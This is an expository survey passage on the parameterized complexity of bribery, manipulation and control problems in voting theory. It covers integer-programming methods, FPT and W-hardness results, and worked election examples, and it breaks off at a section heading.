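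For partition of voters, bribery and manipulation, no such method works for every rule if P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both yes and no answers have short proofs. The two classes do differ if factoring whole numbers is hard. The proof builds artificial rules. In the rule for bribery, the candidates' names encode a logical formula from a family whose members are easy to recognise as satisfiable but hard to satisfy. Each voter's ranking encodes an attempted solution, and a candidate wins if some voter who ranks them first has a correct solution. A briber who can pay one voter knows that p can win, but must solve the formula to find the right vote. Nobody has found this behaviour in a rule that people use, and the usual proofs that a control problem is in P also give a way to find the plan.

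### Control and bribery for a coalition

In a parliamentary election, the chair may want a coalition of parties to reach a given share of the vote, and may also want a favoured party to hold a given share of the coalition's votes. *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when each voter supports the highest-ranked party that is running and seats are proportional to votes.

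| Type of control | Coalition's share only | Favoured party as well |
|---|---|---|
| Adding coalition parties | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Adding opposition parties | Immune | W[2]-hard |
| Deleting coalition parties | Immune | W[1]-hard |
| Deleting opposition parties | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |

The parameter is the number of parties the chair may add or delete, so the problems are hard even when the chair intends only a few changes. The immunities arise because some changes can never gain the coalition votes. A new opposition party can only take votes away from it, and when a coalition party is deleted, its voters either move to another coalition party or leave the coalition. If the chair favours one party in the coalition, these changes can help, because they may weaken that party's partners.

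The problem is easier if the parties lie on a line and each voter ranks them by distance from a point on it. With m parties, only m² + 1 rankings are then possible. To raise the coalition's share, the chair never needs to add more than two parties between neighbouring opposition parties, because a voter who would choose a new party in the middle is closer to one of the two outermost new parties than to any opposition party. An algorithm can therefore treat each of these stretches separately and combine the results in polynomial time. Adding a target for a favoured party makes the problem NP-hard again if the input lists only how many voters hold each ranking. However, the problem stays in P if the coalition occupies one unbroken stretch.

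Barr and colleagues (2026) add an electoral threshold. In the earlier example with 75 voters and a threshold of 12 votes, coalition parties A and B have 20 and 10 votes, and opposition parties X and Y have 25 and 20. A third coalition party, C, is no voter's first choice but is the second choice of all Y's voters. Of X's voters, 20 rank B second and five rank A second. All of A's and B's voters rank X second. The chair can remove one party and wants the coalition to have at least half of the votes that count, and A to have at least half of the coalition's votes.

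| Party removed | Coalition's share | A's share of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 100% |
| X | 73% | 45% |
| Y | 62% | 50% |
| B | 27% | 100% |
| C | 31% | 100% |

Removing X helps the coalition most, but B then overtakes A. Only removing Y meets both targets, because it brings C over the threshold and leaves B below it.

With a threshold, the two immunities can also fail. If B's ten voters ranked A second instead of X, deleting B would give A 30 of 75 votes and raise the coalition's share from 31% to 40%. Adding an opposition party that took ten of Y's 20 votes would leave both that party and Y below the threshold, and the coalition would then have 20 of the 45 votes that count, or 44%.

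Voter control remains in P in this model, as it does for plurality with a single winner. Bribery with one price per voter is also in P, with or without a threshold and even with a favoured party, because a bribed voter can support any party. Swap bribery, like shift bribery, is NP-hard here with a threshold and in P without one. Without a threshold, the briber only needs to know the cost of moving each voter's support to each party.

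## Elections with few candidates

A national election may have millions of voters and only a few candidates. For a fixed number of candidates m, the matching algorithm solves swap bribery in polynomial time by checking up to n^(m!) collections of votes, which puts the problem in XP. But the exponent grows quickly, since m! is 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and 120 for five. In the running time of an FPT algorithm, the exponent of n would not depend on m.

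### Counting voters by ranking

Dorn and Schlotter turn swap bribery into an integer program, which avoids listing the collections. An integer program is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They number the m! possible rankings of the m candidates and group the voters by ranking, so that nᵢ voters hold ranking i. The unknown xᵢⱼ is the number of voters whom the briber moves from ranking i to ranking j.

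Removing c from the five-voter election gives an example with three candidates:

| i | Ranking | Voters | nᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > p | v1 | 1 |
| 2 | a > p > b | v2 | 1 |
| 3 | b > a > p | v3, v5 | 2 |
| 4 | b > p > a | none | 0 |
| 5 | p > a > b | none | 0 |
| 6 | p > b > a | v4 | 1 |

Under Borda, a and b have 6 points each and p has 3. Let xᵢᵢ count the voters whom the briber leaves alone, and let yⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₆ⱼ be the number of voters who hold ranking j after the bribery. The price of changing ranking i into ranking j is dᵢⱼ, the sum over the inverted pairs. The briber can make p win within the budget B exactly when some whole numbers xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 satisfy these conditions:

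- xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢ₆ = nᵢ for each i, so every voter ends up with one ranking.
- The sum of dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all i and j is at most B.
- 2(y₅ + y₆) + y₂ + y₄ ≥ 2(y₁ + y₂) + y₃ + y₅, so p has at least as many points as a.
- 2(y₅ + y₆) + y₂ + y₄ ≥ 2(y₃ + y₄) + y₁ + y₆, so p has at least as many points as b.

If every swap costs 1, a budget of 2 is enough. In one solution, x₁₂ = 1 and x₃₄ = 1, so v1 moves p past b and v3 moves p past a. All three candidates then have 5 points. One swap is not enough. The voters give out 15 points among the three candidates, so p needs at least 5 to win, and one swap raises p's score from 3 to at most 4.

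If there were a million copies of each voter, the program would still have 36 variables and the same inequalities, with only B and the numbers nᵢ changed. But the number of possible collections of votes would grow from 252 to about 2.6 × 10³¹.

Some rules need several sets of inequalities, and the algorithm solves a separate program for each set. Under Bucklin's rule, there is one set for each round in which the count could end. Each set requires that nobody has a majority one round earlier, p has a majority in this round, and no rival has more votes than p. Under Copeland's rule, an algorithm can fix the result of every head-to-head contest in advance. Four candidates have six contests, each with three possible results, so there are 3⁶ = 729 patterns, and the algorithm tries those in which p wins. In both cases, the number of programs depends only on m. Dorn and Schlotter note that the same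 approach works for the possible winner problem, manipulation and several types of control.

### Lenstra's theorem

Integer programming is NP-complete, so writing bribery as an integer program does not by itself make the problem easier. But in 1983, Hendrik Lenstra proved that integer programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed.

His algorithm treats the inequalities as describing a region in a space with one dimension for each variable. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain a whole-number point. If it is narrow in some direction, a few parallel slices contain all its whole-number points, and the algorithm searches each slice in the same way. Each slice has one dimension fewer, so the search eventually ends. For example, the strip where x − y lies between 1/3 and 2/3 is infinitely long but contains no whole-number point, because x −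 y is a whole number at every such point. The algorithm detects this from the direction in which the strip is narrow.

Ravi Kannan later improved the running time to d^O(d) times the length of the input, where d is the number of variables. Dorn and Schlotter's program has m!(m! − 1) variables, since they leave out the xᵢᵢ, so swap bribery is FPT with respect to m whenever the method applies. The running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters, but it is double-exponential in m, at 2^(2^O(m log m)), because the number of variables, itself exponential in m, appears in the exponent.

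*Parameterized Resiliency Problems via Integer Linear Programming* (2016) extends the method to elections in which an opponent bribes first. Deciding whether p can still win whatever the opponent does with a given budget is also FPT with respect to m at unit prices. In the three-candidate example, an opponent with one swap can raise the cost of making p win from 2 to 3, for instance by moving p down in v4. The opponent cannot raise it further, because the briber can undo the swap for 1.

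### Why individual prices are a problem

The program has a single price dᵢⱼ for each pair of rankings, so voters with the same ranking must charge the same. Dorn and Schlotter state their theorem without this restriction, but their proof relies on it. In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) credit Bredereck and colleagues with pointing this out, and describe the theorem as covering only uniform prices, where swapping two given candidates costs the same for every voter.

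Suppose v3 and v5, who both rank b > a > p in the example, have different prices. Voter v3 charges 1 for swapping a with p and 9 for swapping b with p, while v5 charges 3 for each swap. Moving p up one place is cheaper in v3's ranking (1 instead of 3), but moving p to the top is cheaper in v5's (6 instead of 10). A program that records only how many voters move from b > a > p to another ranking therefore cannot compute the cost of those moves.

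$Bribery avoids this difficulty because each voter has one price for any change. The briber buys the cheapest voters in each group first, so the number bought from each group determines the cost. Voters with swap prices cannot always be ordered this way. The program could instead have a separate group for each combination of ranking and price list, but there may be as many combinations as voters. The number of variables would then grow with n, and Lenstra's theorem would no longer give an FPT algorithm.

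In 2014, Bredereck, Chen and four co-authors listed nine research challenges for computational social choice. The first was to replace algorithms based on Lenstra's theorem, which they called "mainly of theoretical interest", with more direct ones. The second was to determine, for each voting rule, whether swap bribery and shift bribery with individual prices are FPT with respect to the number of candidates or W[1]-hard. According to *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (2018), for a long time researchers knew of FPT algorithms for swap bribery only with uniform prices.

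### One block per voter

Knop and his co-authors solved the second challenge for many common rules in a paper they first presented at a conference in 2017. They gave every voter a separate set of variables. Their program therefore grows with the electorate, but its constraints have a regular structure called n-fold. With three voters, the table of coefficients looks like this:

| | Variables of v1 | Variables of v2 | Variables of v3 |
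|---|---|---|---|
| Linking constraints | D | D | D |
| Constraints on v1 alone | A | 0 | 0 |
| Constraints on v2 alone | 0 | A | 0 |
| Constraints on v3 alone | 0 | 0 | A |

D and A are small matrices that are the same for every voter. Copies of D fill the top rows of the full matrix, which are the linking constraints that connect the voters. Below them, copies of A run down the diagonal, and every other entry is zero. Each additional voter adds one column and one row of blocks, but no linking constraints.

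The prices appear only in the total cost that the program minimizes, not in this table. Each variable can have its own coefficient in that total, so two voters with the same ranking can charge different prices even though their blocks are identical.

In each voter's block, Knop and colleagues use one variable for the new position of each candidate, and these positions must be distinct numbers from 1 to m. For every pair of candidates, another variable is 1 if the bribery has inverted the pair and 0 otherwise. The cost of the new ranking is the sum of these pair variables, each multiplied by its swap price. The block also calculates how many points the voter gives each candidate, so under a scoring rule the linking constraints only have to compare p's total with each rival's.

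Statements such as "x is at least y" need to become linear inequalities too. If x and y are positions from 1 to m, and v can only be 0 or 1, the condition

1 + (x − y) ≤ m·v ≤ m + (x − y)

makes v equal 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. With four candidates, x = 3 and y = 1 give 3 ≤ 4v ≤ 6, so v = 1. With the positions reversed, the condition is −1 ≤ 4v ≤ 2, so v = 0. With such devices, a block needs only about m² variables, far fewer than one for each of the m! rankings when m is large.

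To solve the program, Knop and colleagues use an algorithm that Hemmecke, Onn and Romanchuk published in 2013. It starts with a bribery that works and repeatedly looks for a cheaper one. In the original five-voter election under Borda, with every swap costing 1, it could start by moving p to the top of every vote:

| Step | Total cost | p | b | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move p to the top of every vote | 9 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
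| Restore v5's original ranking | 6 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Move p back down two places in v3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

No cheaper bribery exists, since p cannot win with three swaps. Each improvement in this example changes only one vote. In general, several votes may have to change together, but if any improvement exists, then one exists that changes only a limited number of blocks. This limit depends on the size of the blocks, not their number. The algorithm can find such an improvement by going through the voters one at a time and tracking the combined effect on the linking constraints.

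Suppose there are r linking constraints, each block has t variables and s constraints of its own, and no coefficient is larger than a. The running time is then a^O(trs + t²s)·n³, times the length of the numbers in the input. In the bribery program, r, s, t and a are all at most proportional to m², so the exponent is proportional to m⁶ and the time is

2^O(m⁶ log m)·n³.

This bound covers every scoring rule under which a voter gives no candidate more than m points, including Borda and k-approval. Without a limit like this, the coefficients could be so large that a would no longer depend only on m. The bound also holds for Copeland and all other rules that depend only on who wins each head-to-head contest. For maximin and Bucklin, n³ becomes n⁴, because the algorithm also has to try every value of a number that can be as large as n.

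### Other forms of bribery and control

Knop and colleagues designed their program for a more general problem, which they call Multi-Bribery. A briber can pay for individual swaps, pay a one-time fee for influencing a voter, change how many candidates a voter approves of, and add or remove voters. Many earlier problems are special cases in which some of these actions are free and others are too expensive to use:

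| Problem | Changing a ranking | Adding or removing voters |
|---|---|---|
| $Bribery | One fee per voter, after which swaps are free | Not allowed |
| Manipulation | Free for manipulators, not allowed for others | Not allowed |
| Swap bribery | A price for each swap | Not allowed |
| Shift bribery | A price for each swap that moves p up | Not allowed |
| Control by adding or deleting voters | Not allowed | A price for each voter |
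| Dodgson score | 1 per swap, under Condorcet voting | Not allowed |
| Young score | Not allowed | 1 per deleted voter, under Condorcet voting |

(A candidate's Young score is the smallest number of voters whose removal makes that candidate the Condorcet winner.)

The one-time fee can also represent voters that the ordinary swap model cannot, such as one who charges a flat 5 for any change. For voter control, each block has a variable that is 1 if the voter takes part and 0 if not, and the voter's points count only if it is 1. The possible winner problem is also covered because it reduces to swap bribery. For Young scores, the new algorithm was the first improvement since 1977.

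When m is small, the chair can solve candidate control problems without an integer program by counting the votes for every possible set of candidates. There are at most 2^m such sets, where m includes any spoilers the chair could add. The same approach works for partitions of the candidates. Candidate control is therefore FPT with respect to m under any rule whose winners are easy to compute.

These results do not extend to voters with arbitrary weights. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that weighted $Bribery under plurality is NP-complete with only two candidates, so the problem is not even in XP with respect to m unless P equals NP.

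### Kemeny's rule

Swap bribery is also FPT with respect to m under Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes. Knop and colleagues gave the first FPT algorithm for this case. For each ranking with p first, it looks for the cheapest bribery after which no ranking without p first is closer to the votes. With four candidates, this means comparing each of six rankings with 18 others. Each comparison needs its own linking constraint, so the number of these constraints grows with m! rather than m². This raises the bound on the running time to 2^O((m!)⁶ log m)·n³, which is double-exponential again.

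### Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs

Faliszewski and colleagues showed that several types of control under Copeland voting are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to the number of candidates, m. Their algorithms try every possible pattern of head-to-head results between the candidates.

Schulze's rule and ranked pairs also depend on the margin of each pairwise victory. Trying every possible set of margins would take too long because their number grows with the number of voters. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012) avoids this by trying every possible explanation of how a candidate could win the election. An explanation states which margins are at least as large as which others, so the number of explanations depends only on the number of candidates, m. For each one, an integer program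 with (m!)² variables checks whether some bribery makes all the comparisons true.

In the five-voter election, changing v3's vote to p > b > a > c makes p a joint winner under Schulze's rule. After the change, p beats b, b beats a, and a beats p, each by 3 to 2, and all three beat c. The weakest victory in the chain from p through b to a is as large as a's direct victory over p, so p does not lose to a. The explanation of p's victory includes how these margins compare but not their sizes, so the same explanation would work with five million voters.

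An explanation that p does not lose to a rival consists of one chain from p to the rival and, from every chain from the rival back to p, one victory or defeat whose margin is no larger than any margin in the first chain. For ranked pairs, an explanation lists the contests in the order the rule considers them, along with whether the rule accepts each result or skips it because earlier results have already settled the order of the two candidates.

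With this method, Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that bribery and voter control are FPT with respect to m under both rules, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or lose. For partition of voters, the algorithm tries every pair of explanations, one for each preliminary election. The program then computes how many voters with each ranking to put in each part. The final needs no further variables, because everyone votes in it and its result depends only on who advances.

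Researchers had proved 15 of the 22 standard types of control NP-hard under Schulze's rule, and every type of bribery, control and manipulation that Parkes and Xia had studied was NP-hard under ranked pairs. All these problems are FPT with respect to the number of candidates, m. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also proved three types of destructive candidate control under Schulze's rule FPT, although nobody had yet determined whether they were in P or NP-complete.

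Weighted manipulation under ranked pairs is in P for up to four candidates but NP-complete for every fixed number from five upwards. It is FPT when parameterized by both the number of candidates and the number of different weights among the manipulators.

### Running times in theory and practice

Later in 2017, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, in *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications*, reduced the time for scoring rules to m^O(m²)·T³, times a factor that grows with the logarithms of n and the highest price. T is the number of voter types, where two voters have the same type if they share a ranking and a price list. T is at most n, and much smaller if many voters share a type.

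This faster algorithm returns to counting voters but uses one block per type. Each block has m! variables, one for each possible new ranking, and a single constraint of its own, requiring these variables to add up to the number of voters of that type. The simplest change within a block moves one voter from one target ranking to another. Because the constraint is simple, the running time depends on the number of variables in a block only through that number raised to a power proportional to the number of linking constraints. Scoring rules have m − 1 linking constraints, and m! is at most m^m, which leads to the bound m^O(m²). Copeland needs a linking constraint for each head-to-head contest, and its bound is m^O(m⁴).

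The following figures show how the bounds for scoring rules grow with m. They use 1 for every constant hidden by the O notation and leave out the factors that depend on the voters, so they are not estimates of actual running times.

| Candidates | Lenstra's method | One block per voter | One block per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁴⁴ | 10^348 | 2 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10^1,514 | 10^2,466 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 10^59,330 | 10^10,921 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
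| 6 | 10^2,958,000 | 10^36,305 | 10²⁸ |

On these figures, using one block per voter improves on Lenstra's method only with five or more candidates. The figures in the last column are much lower, but they are sensitive to the hidden constants. If the exponent were ten times as large, the figure for four candidates would be about 10⁹⁶.

In *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming*, Eisenbrand, Hunkenschröder and colleagues (2019) gave an algorithm that solves n-fold programs in time nearly proportional to the number of blocks. For the program with one block per voter, this reduces the running time's dependence on the number of voters from n³ to roughly n log n.

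It is less clear how much further the running time's dependence on m can be reduced. In 2017, Knop and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for most of their applications. But swap bribery under Borda is NP-complete when m is unbounded, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in both m and n unless P equals NP.

These algorithms remain mainly theoretical. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state that the constant factor in theirs is too large for practical use, and the two papers by Knop and colleagues contain proofs and time bounds but no experiments. An ordinary integer-programming solver can still easily handle the 36-variable program for three candidates. The programs described earlier for a related problem, computing the margin of victory under instant-runoff voting, also work on real elections.

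## Other parameters: voters, budget and size of the change

The number of voters, the briber's budget and the number of swaps needed to make p win can also serve as parameters. A hiring committee may have five members and three hundred applicants, and a program that merges the rankings of three search engines has three voters and millions of candidates. Such elections have few voters but too many candidates for algorithms that are fast only when there are few candidates. In other elections, the briber has little money, or p is so close to winning that a few swaps would be enough.

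### Small budgets

If every swap costs at least 1, a briber with budget B can make at most B swaps. With n voters and m candidates, there are n(m − 1) neighbouring pairs to swap at each step, so an algorithm can try every sequence of swaps in about (nm)^B steps. Swap bribery is therefore in XP with respect to the budget, under any rule whose winners are easy to compute. But with five voters, 100 candidates and a budget of 10, there are about 9 × 10²⁶ sequences. If some swaps are free, this method fails, because the problem with budget 0 is then the possible winner problem.

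Dorn and Schlotter's reduction for 2-approval, with swap prices of 1 and 1 + ε, shows that any algorithm is unlikely to keep the budget out of the exponent of the input size. It starts from Multicolored Clique, the version of Clique with q colour classes. Like Clique, this problem is W[1]-hard with respect to q, but it is easier to turn into an election because each colour and each pair of colours can have its own part of the election. A larger network adds votes and candidates to these parts, but the number of parts depends only on q.

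The budget, q³ + 10q², also depends only on the number of colours q and not on the size of the network. For three colours it is 117. Swap bribery stays W[1]-hard with respect to the budget even if every voter charges the same price for swapping a given pair of candidates and the briber may make at most four swaps in each vote.

### Few voters and colour-coding

When k is part of the input, swap bribery under k-approval is NP-complete even for one voter, so having few voters can make the problem easier only if k is small too. For constant k, with m candidates and n voters, trying every set of approved candidates in every vote takes about m^(kn) steps. Dorn and Schlotter remove n from the exponent of m by using colour-coding, a technique from graph algorithms.

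The algorithm uses the fact that n voters can approve at most nk different candidates between them. It first lists the possible patterns of approvals after the bribery, without deciding who the approved candidates are. To do this, it numbers nk roles, reserves role 1 for p, and tries every way for the voters to approve k roles each such that no role gets more approvals than role 1. There are fewer than (nk)^(nk) such patterns.

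In the five-voter election under 2-approval, one pattern is {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {3, 4}. Roles 1, 2 and 3 have three approvals each, and role 4 has one. Swapping b and p in v1 produces this pattern, with a in role 2, b in role 3 and c in role 4.

To find candidates for the roles, the algorithm colours every candidate except p with a randomly chosen role number. In each vote, it then looks for the cheapest k candidates to approve whose colours match that voter's part of the pattern. For the pattern above, the chance that a, b and c all get the right colours is 1 in 27. This chance doesn't depend on the number of candidates in the election, because the colours of candidates whom nobody approves in the solution don't matter. Repeating these steps enough times finds a solution with high probability, and a suitable fixed list of colourings can replace the random ones.

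Two voters may end up approving different candidates of the same colour. This does no harm, since no candidate can get more approvals than its colour has in the pattern, and p has at least that many. So once the colours are fixed, the algorithm can deal with each vote separately. The deterministic version takes

2^O(nk log(nk)) · m^(k+1) log m

steps. Under 2-approval the exponent of m is 3, however many voters there are.

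The number k probably has to stay in the exponent, because Dorn and Schlotter prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k even with a single voter. To test whether a network of N nodes has a clique of size k, they let the voter approve k + 1 candidates and rank k + 1 fillers first, then the nodes, then p.

For example, suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, node 4 is linked only to node 3, and k = 3. The voter ranks d1 > d2 > d3 > d4 > c1 > c2 > c3 > c4 > p and approves four candidates. The prices are as follows:

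- Moving p past a node costs 16.
- Swapping two nodes costs 1 if they are linked and nothing otherwise.
- Moving a node past d1 costs 4, minus 1 for every link to a node listed before it.
- All other swaps are free.

Moving p past a node costs 16 and the budget is 25, so p can pass only one node. The other three must take the first three places, with p fourth and all the fillers below. Each of these three nodes costs 4, minus 1 for every link to an earlier node that also stays above p. Keeping nodes 1, 2 and 3 above p costs 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, which brings the total to 25, exactly the budget. Keeping nodes 1, 2 and 4 costs 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which brings the total to 27 and exceeds the budget.

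Dividing voters into fractions does not remove this obstacle. In the continuum model of Koutecký and colleagues, k-approval swap bribery is in P for every fixed k, but they prove that it is not FPT with respect to k unless FPT equals W[1].

### Budget and voters together

When k is part of the input, swap bribery under k-approval is easy if the budget B and the number of voters n are both small, but not if only one of them is. If every swap costs at least 1, Dorn and Schlotter can shrink the election to a kernel with O(n²B) votes and O(n²B²) candidates.

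Suppose three search engines each rank a million pages and approve their top 1,000, and the budget is 5. In each ranking, only the ten pages in places 996 to 1,005 can gain or lose an approval. So at most 30 pages can change their score, and of the others, only p and the page with the most approvals matter. The algorithm cuts each ranking down to the ten places around the boundary, then adds voters and dummy candidates to restore the original scores. By the algorithm's size bounds, the new election has at most 99 votes and 995 candidates, even if the engines rank a billion pages.

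This method also requires that no swap is free. Dorn and Schlotter point out that the possible winner problem is NP-complete for a fixed number of votes under k-approval (with k in the input), Borda and Bucklin. With free swaps, swap bribery under these rules is therefore hard even if the budget is 0 and the number of voters is constant.

### Shift bribery: how far p moves

Shift bribery under k-approval is in P, so parameters matter only for harder rules. Bredereck and colleagues studied Borda, maximin and Copeland with the price families introduced earlier:

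| Parameter | Rule | Unit | Convex | Sortable | All-or-nothing | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places p moves | Borda, maximin | FPT | FPT | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Places p moves | Copeland | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Voters bribed | All three | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Budget | Borda, maximin | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
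| Budget | Copeland | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Voters in the election | All three | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | FPT | W[1]-hard |

Under Borda, moving p up t places in total raises its score by exactly t, so the algorithm can list the rivals who would still be ahead. Since t moves can lower the scores of at most t rivals, the attempt fails if the list has more than t rivals. In the five-voter election with t = 4, p would have 10 points, and only b, with 11, is on the list.

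The algorithm then discards most of the voters. Two voters are interchangeable if moving p up by the same number of places makes it pass the same rivals on the list. For each number of places and each set of listed rivals, the algorithm needs to keep only the t cheapest voters. This leaves at most 2^t(t + 1)t voters, or 320 for t = 4, however large the electorate, and the algorithm can try every way of moving p in their votes.

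A similar argument works for maximin. To reach a score of s, p must pass every rival against whom it now has fewer than s votes, so a few moves can be enough only if there are few such rivals.

Copeland does not narrow the choice in this way, because p gains nothing from passing a rival until it ties or wins their head-to-head contest, and it may have many contests to choose from. Bredereck and colleagues reduce from Clique, making each node a candidate who beats p. To look for a triangle in a network of 101 nodes, they give p 199 points, the leader 202, and everyone else at most 153. Only the leader is ahead of p, but p can catch up by winning any three of its 101 contests against nodes.

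Each node beats p by three votes, so p has to pass a node in two votes to beat it. For each link, one voter ranks the link's two ends in the top two places and p third. The briber's budget allows moving p to the top of three such votes. This moves p past two nodes in each vote, which is enough to beat three nodes only if the three links form a triangle. The moves total six places, a number that depends only on the size of the clique.

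### Few bribed voters and small budgets

Even when only a few voters can be bribed, the preferred candidate p can move up many places in each bribed vote. A single bribed voter may have ranked a hundred rivals above p, so choosing which voters to bribe amounts to choosing sets of rivals for p to pass. This is the Set Cover problem, which is W[2]-hard with respect to the number of sets chosen.

The NP-hardness proofs of Elkind and colleagues already had this form, but they reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, so they don't show hardness for this parameter. If K triples must exactly cover all the elements, there are only 3K elements and a limited number of different triples (20 when K = 2), so the whole instance is small when K is small. Bredereck and colleagues therefore adapt the proofs to sets of any size, which gives the W[2]-hardness in the table.

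A small budget limits either the number of moves or the number of bribed voters, depending on the prices. When each place costs 1, a budget of 10 allows ten moves. With convex prices, any free moves come before the paid ones. The briber can make all the free moves at the start, because moving p up never hurts p under these rules, and every further place costs at least 1. With all-or-nothing prices, a budget of 10 may take p to the top of ten votes, past any number of rivals.

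If voters influence one another, the problem is W[2]-hard with respect to the budget, even with unit prices. Hota and colleagues show this by a reduction from Dominating Set, which is W[2]-hard with respect to the size of the dominating set. In their reduction, the budget equals that size. They also report W[2]-hardness with respect to the largest number of links any voter has, but give an exact algorithm for networks of bounded treewidth, meaning those structurally close to trees.

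### Shift bribery with few voters

With all-or-nothing prices, the briber either leaves p where it is in each vote or moves it to the top. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n voters, so the problem is FPT with respect to the number of voters. Under the other price families, the briber must also decide how far to move p in each vote. This gives up to mⁿ combinations, and the problem is W[1]-hard. In their abstract, Bredereck and colleagues describe shift bribery with few voters as mostly tractable, but outside the all-or-nothing case that holds only for approximate solutions.

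Their proof for Copeland, which also uses Multicolored Clique, shows how a few voters can represent a large network. Each colour has two voters, who list its vertices in opposite orders. How far p moves in the two votes determines which vertex is selected. Each vertex has a large block of candidates, which p must pass in at least one of the two votes to win enough contests. The budget is too small for p to move far in both, so the two moves can overlap only at a single vertex.

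The links are also candidates, and p passes a link in both votes of a colour only if the link ends at the vertex selected for that colour. For three colours there are nine voters, and each link initially beats p by 8 to 1. To beat a link, p has to pass it in four votes, so the briber must have selected the vertices at both ends. The number of voters stays the same even if each colour has thousands of vertices.

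Bredereck and some of his co-authors later proved the same hardness for Borda, and their technique also works for maximin.

### Control with few changes

A chair who may add or delete at most k candidates or voters can try every set of up to k, so these types of control are in XP with respect to k. Removing k from the exponent of the input size is usually impossible unless the W-classes collapse. For adding candidates under plurality, this follows from the Hitting Set construction, in which the chair must add k spoilers who together hit every set. Hitting Set is W[2]-hard with respect to k because it is Set Cover with elements and sets exchanged. Adding candidates is therefore W[2]-hard with respect to the number added, whether the chair wants p to win or the rival to lose.

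For deleting candidates, the same construction proves hardness only with respect to the number of candidates left in the race, which is k + 2. It does not show whether the problem is hard when the chair deletes only a few candidates, because the chair deletes m − k of the m elements, and that number can be large when k is small.

*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) collects results on voter control under Condorcet voting, for a chair who wants a particular candidate to win. Liu and co-authors proved in 2009 that adding voters is W[1]-hard even when the parameter is the number of added voters plus the number already registered, and that deleting voters is W[1]-hard with respect to the number deleted. A later reduction by Liu and Zhu implies that deleting voters is W[2]-hard with respect to the number left.

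Control is typically hard when the parameter is the number of changes. Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, cite this work and a 2009 paper by Betzler and Uhlmann on candidate control as examples.

### Candidate control with few voters

If the total number of voters is small, including any the chair could register, voter control is easy because the chair can try every set of voters. Candidate control is less predictable. Chen and colleagues obtain the following results in the nonunique-winner model, some of them from earlier papers:

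| Rule | Win, adding | Win, deleting | Lose, adding or deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | W[1]-hard | FPT | FPT |
| Veto | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | FPT |
| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | FPT |
| Maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | P | P |
| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters | P |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters | P |

(The W[1]-hard problems in the table are all in XP. For Copeland with α = 0 or 1, the hardness comes from Betzler and Uhlmann.)

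Plurality and veto are both NP-hard to control by deleting candidates when the number of voters is unlimited, so the difference between them here is surprising. It arises because deleting a candidate under plurality never lowers anyone else's score. An algorithm can therefore try all 2ⁿ sets of voters who might have p on top at the end. For each set, it deletes every candidate that a voter in the set ranks above p. It then deletes any rival with more first places than the set has voters, since no other deletion could lower that rival's score, and repeats this until no such rival is left. In the five-voter election, if the set is v2 and v4, the algorithm deletes a, because v2 ranks a above p. Then b has three first places, so it deletes b too, and p beats c by 3 to 2.

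Under veto, deleting other candidates never removes a veto from p. If p has at least one veto, p can win only if every remaining rival has at least one too. With n voters there are only n vetoes, so the chair can keep at most n candidates, and the difficulty is choosing which ones.

For adding candidates under plurality, Chen and colleagues again reduce from Multicolored Clique. Each vertex is a spoiler, and each edge adds two more, one for each endpoint. For each pair of colours, two votes list each vertex next to the spoilers for its edges, just before them in one vote and just after them in the other. If the chair adds a vertex and a spoiler for one of its edges, each comes ahead of the other in one vote. If the edge belongs to a different vertex, the same candidate comes first in both votes and gets one point too many for p to win. The number of votes depends only on the number of colours.

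Stopping a candidate d from winning is easier because the algorithm can test one rival x at a time. Only a spoiler's position in each vote affects the comparison between d and x, and that position can be above both, between them or below both. With n voters, there are therefore at most 3ⁿ kinds of spoiler, and under plurality adding two of the same kind has no more effect than adding one. Chen and colleagues call such a list of positions a candidate's signature.

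For Borda, a constant number of voters is enough for NP-hardness because Vertex Cover is NP-complete on graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges, and eight votes can encode any such graph. This encoding is possible because the edges can always be divided into four groups so that no two edges in a group share a vertex.

In some elections, removing one candidate also removes others. For example, a committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications must also reject everyone who has fewer. Chen and colleagues show that constructive control by deleting such bundles is NP-hard with a single voter, under every rule that elects a candidate whom all voters rank first. Their reduction is from Set Cover. The voter ranks the elements above the preferred candidate p and the sets below p. Deleting a set also deletes its elements, so p reaches the top only when the deleted sets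 cover every element.

### Rules that follow an agenda

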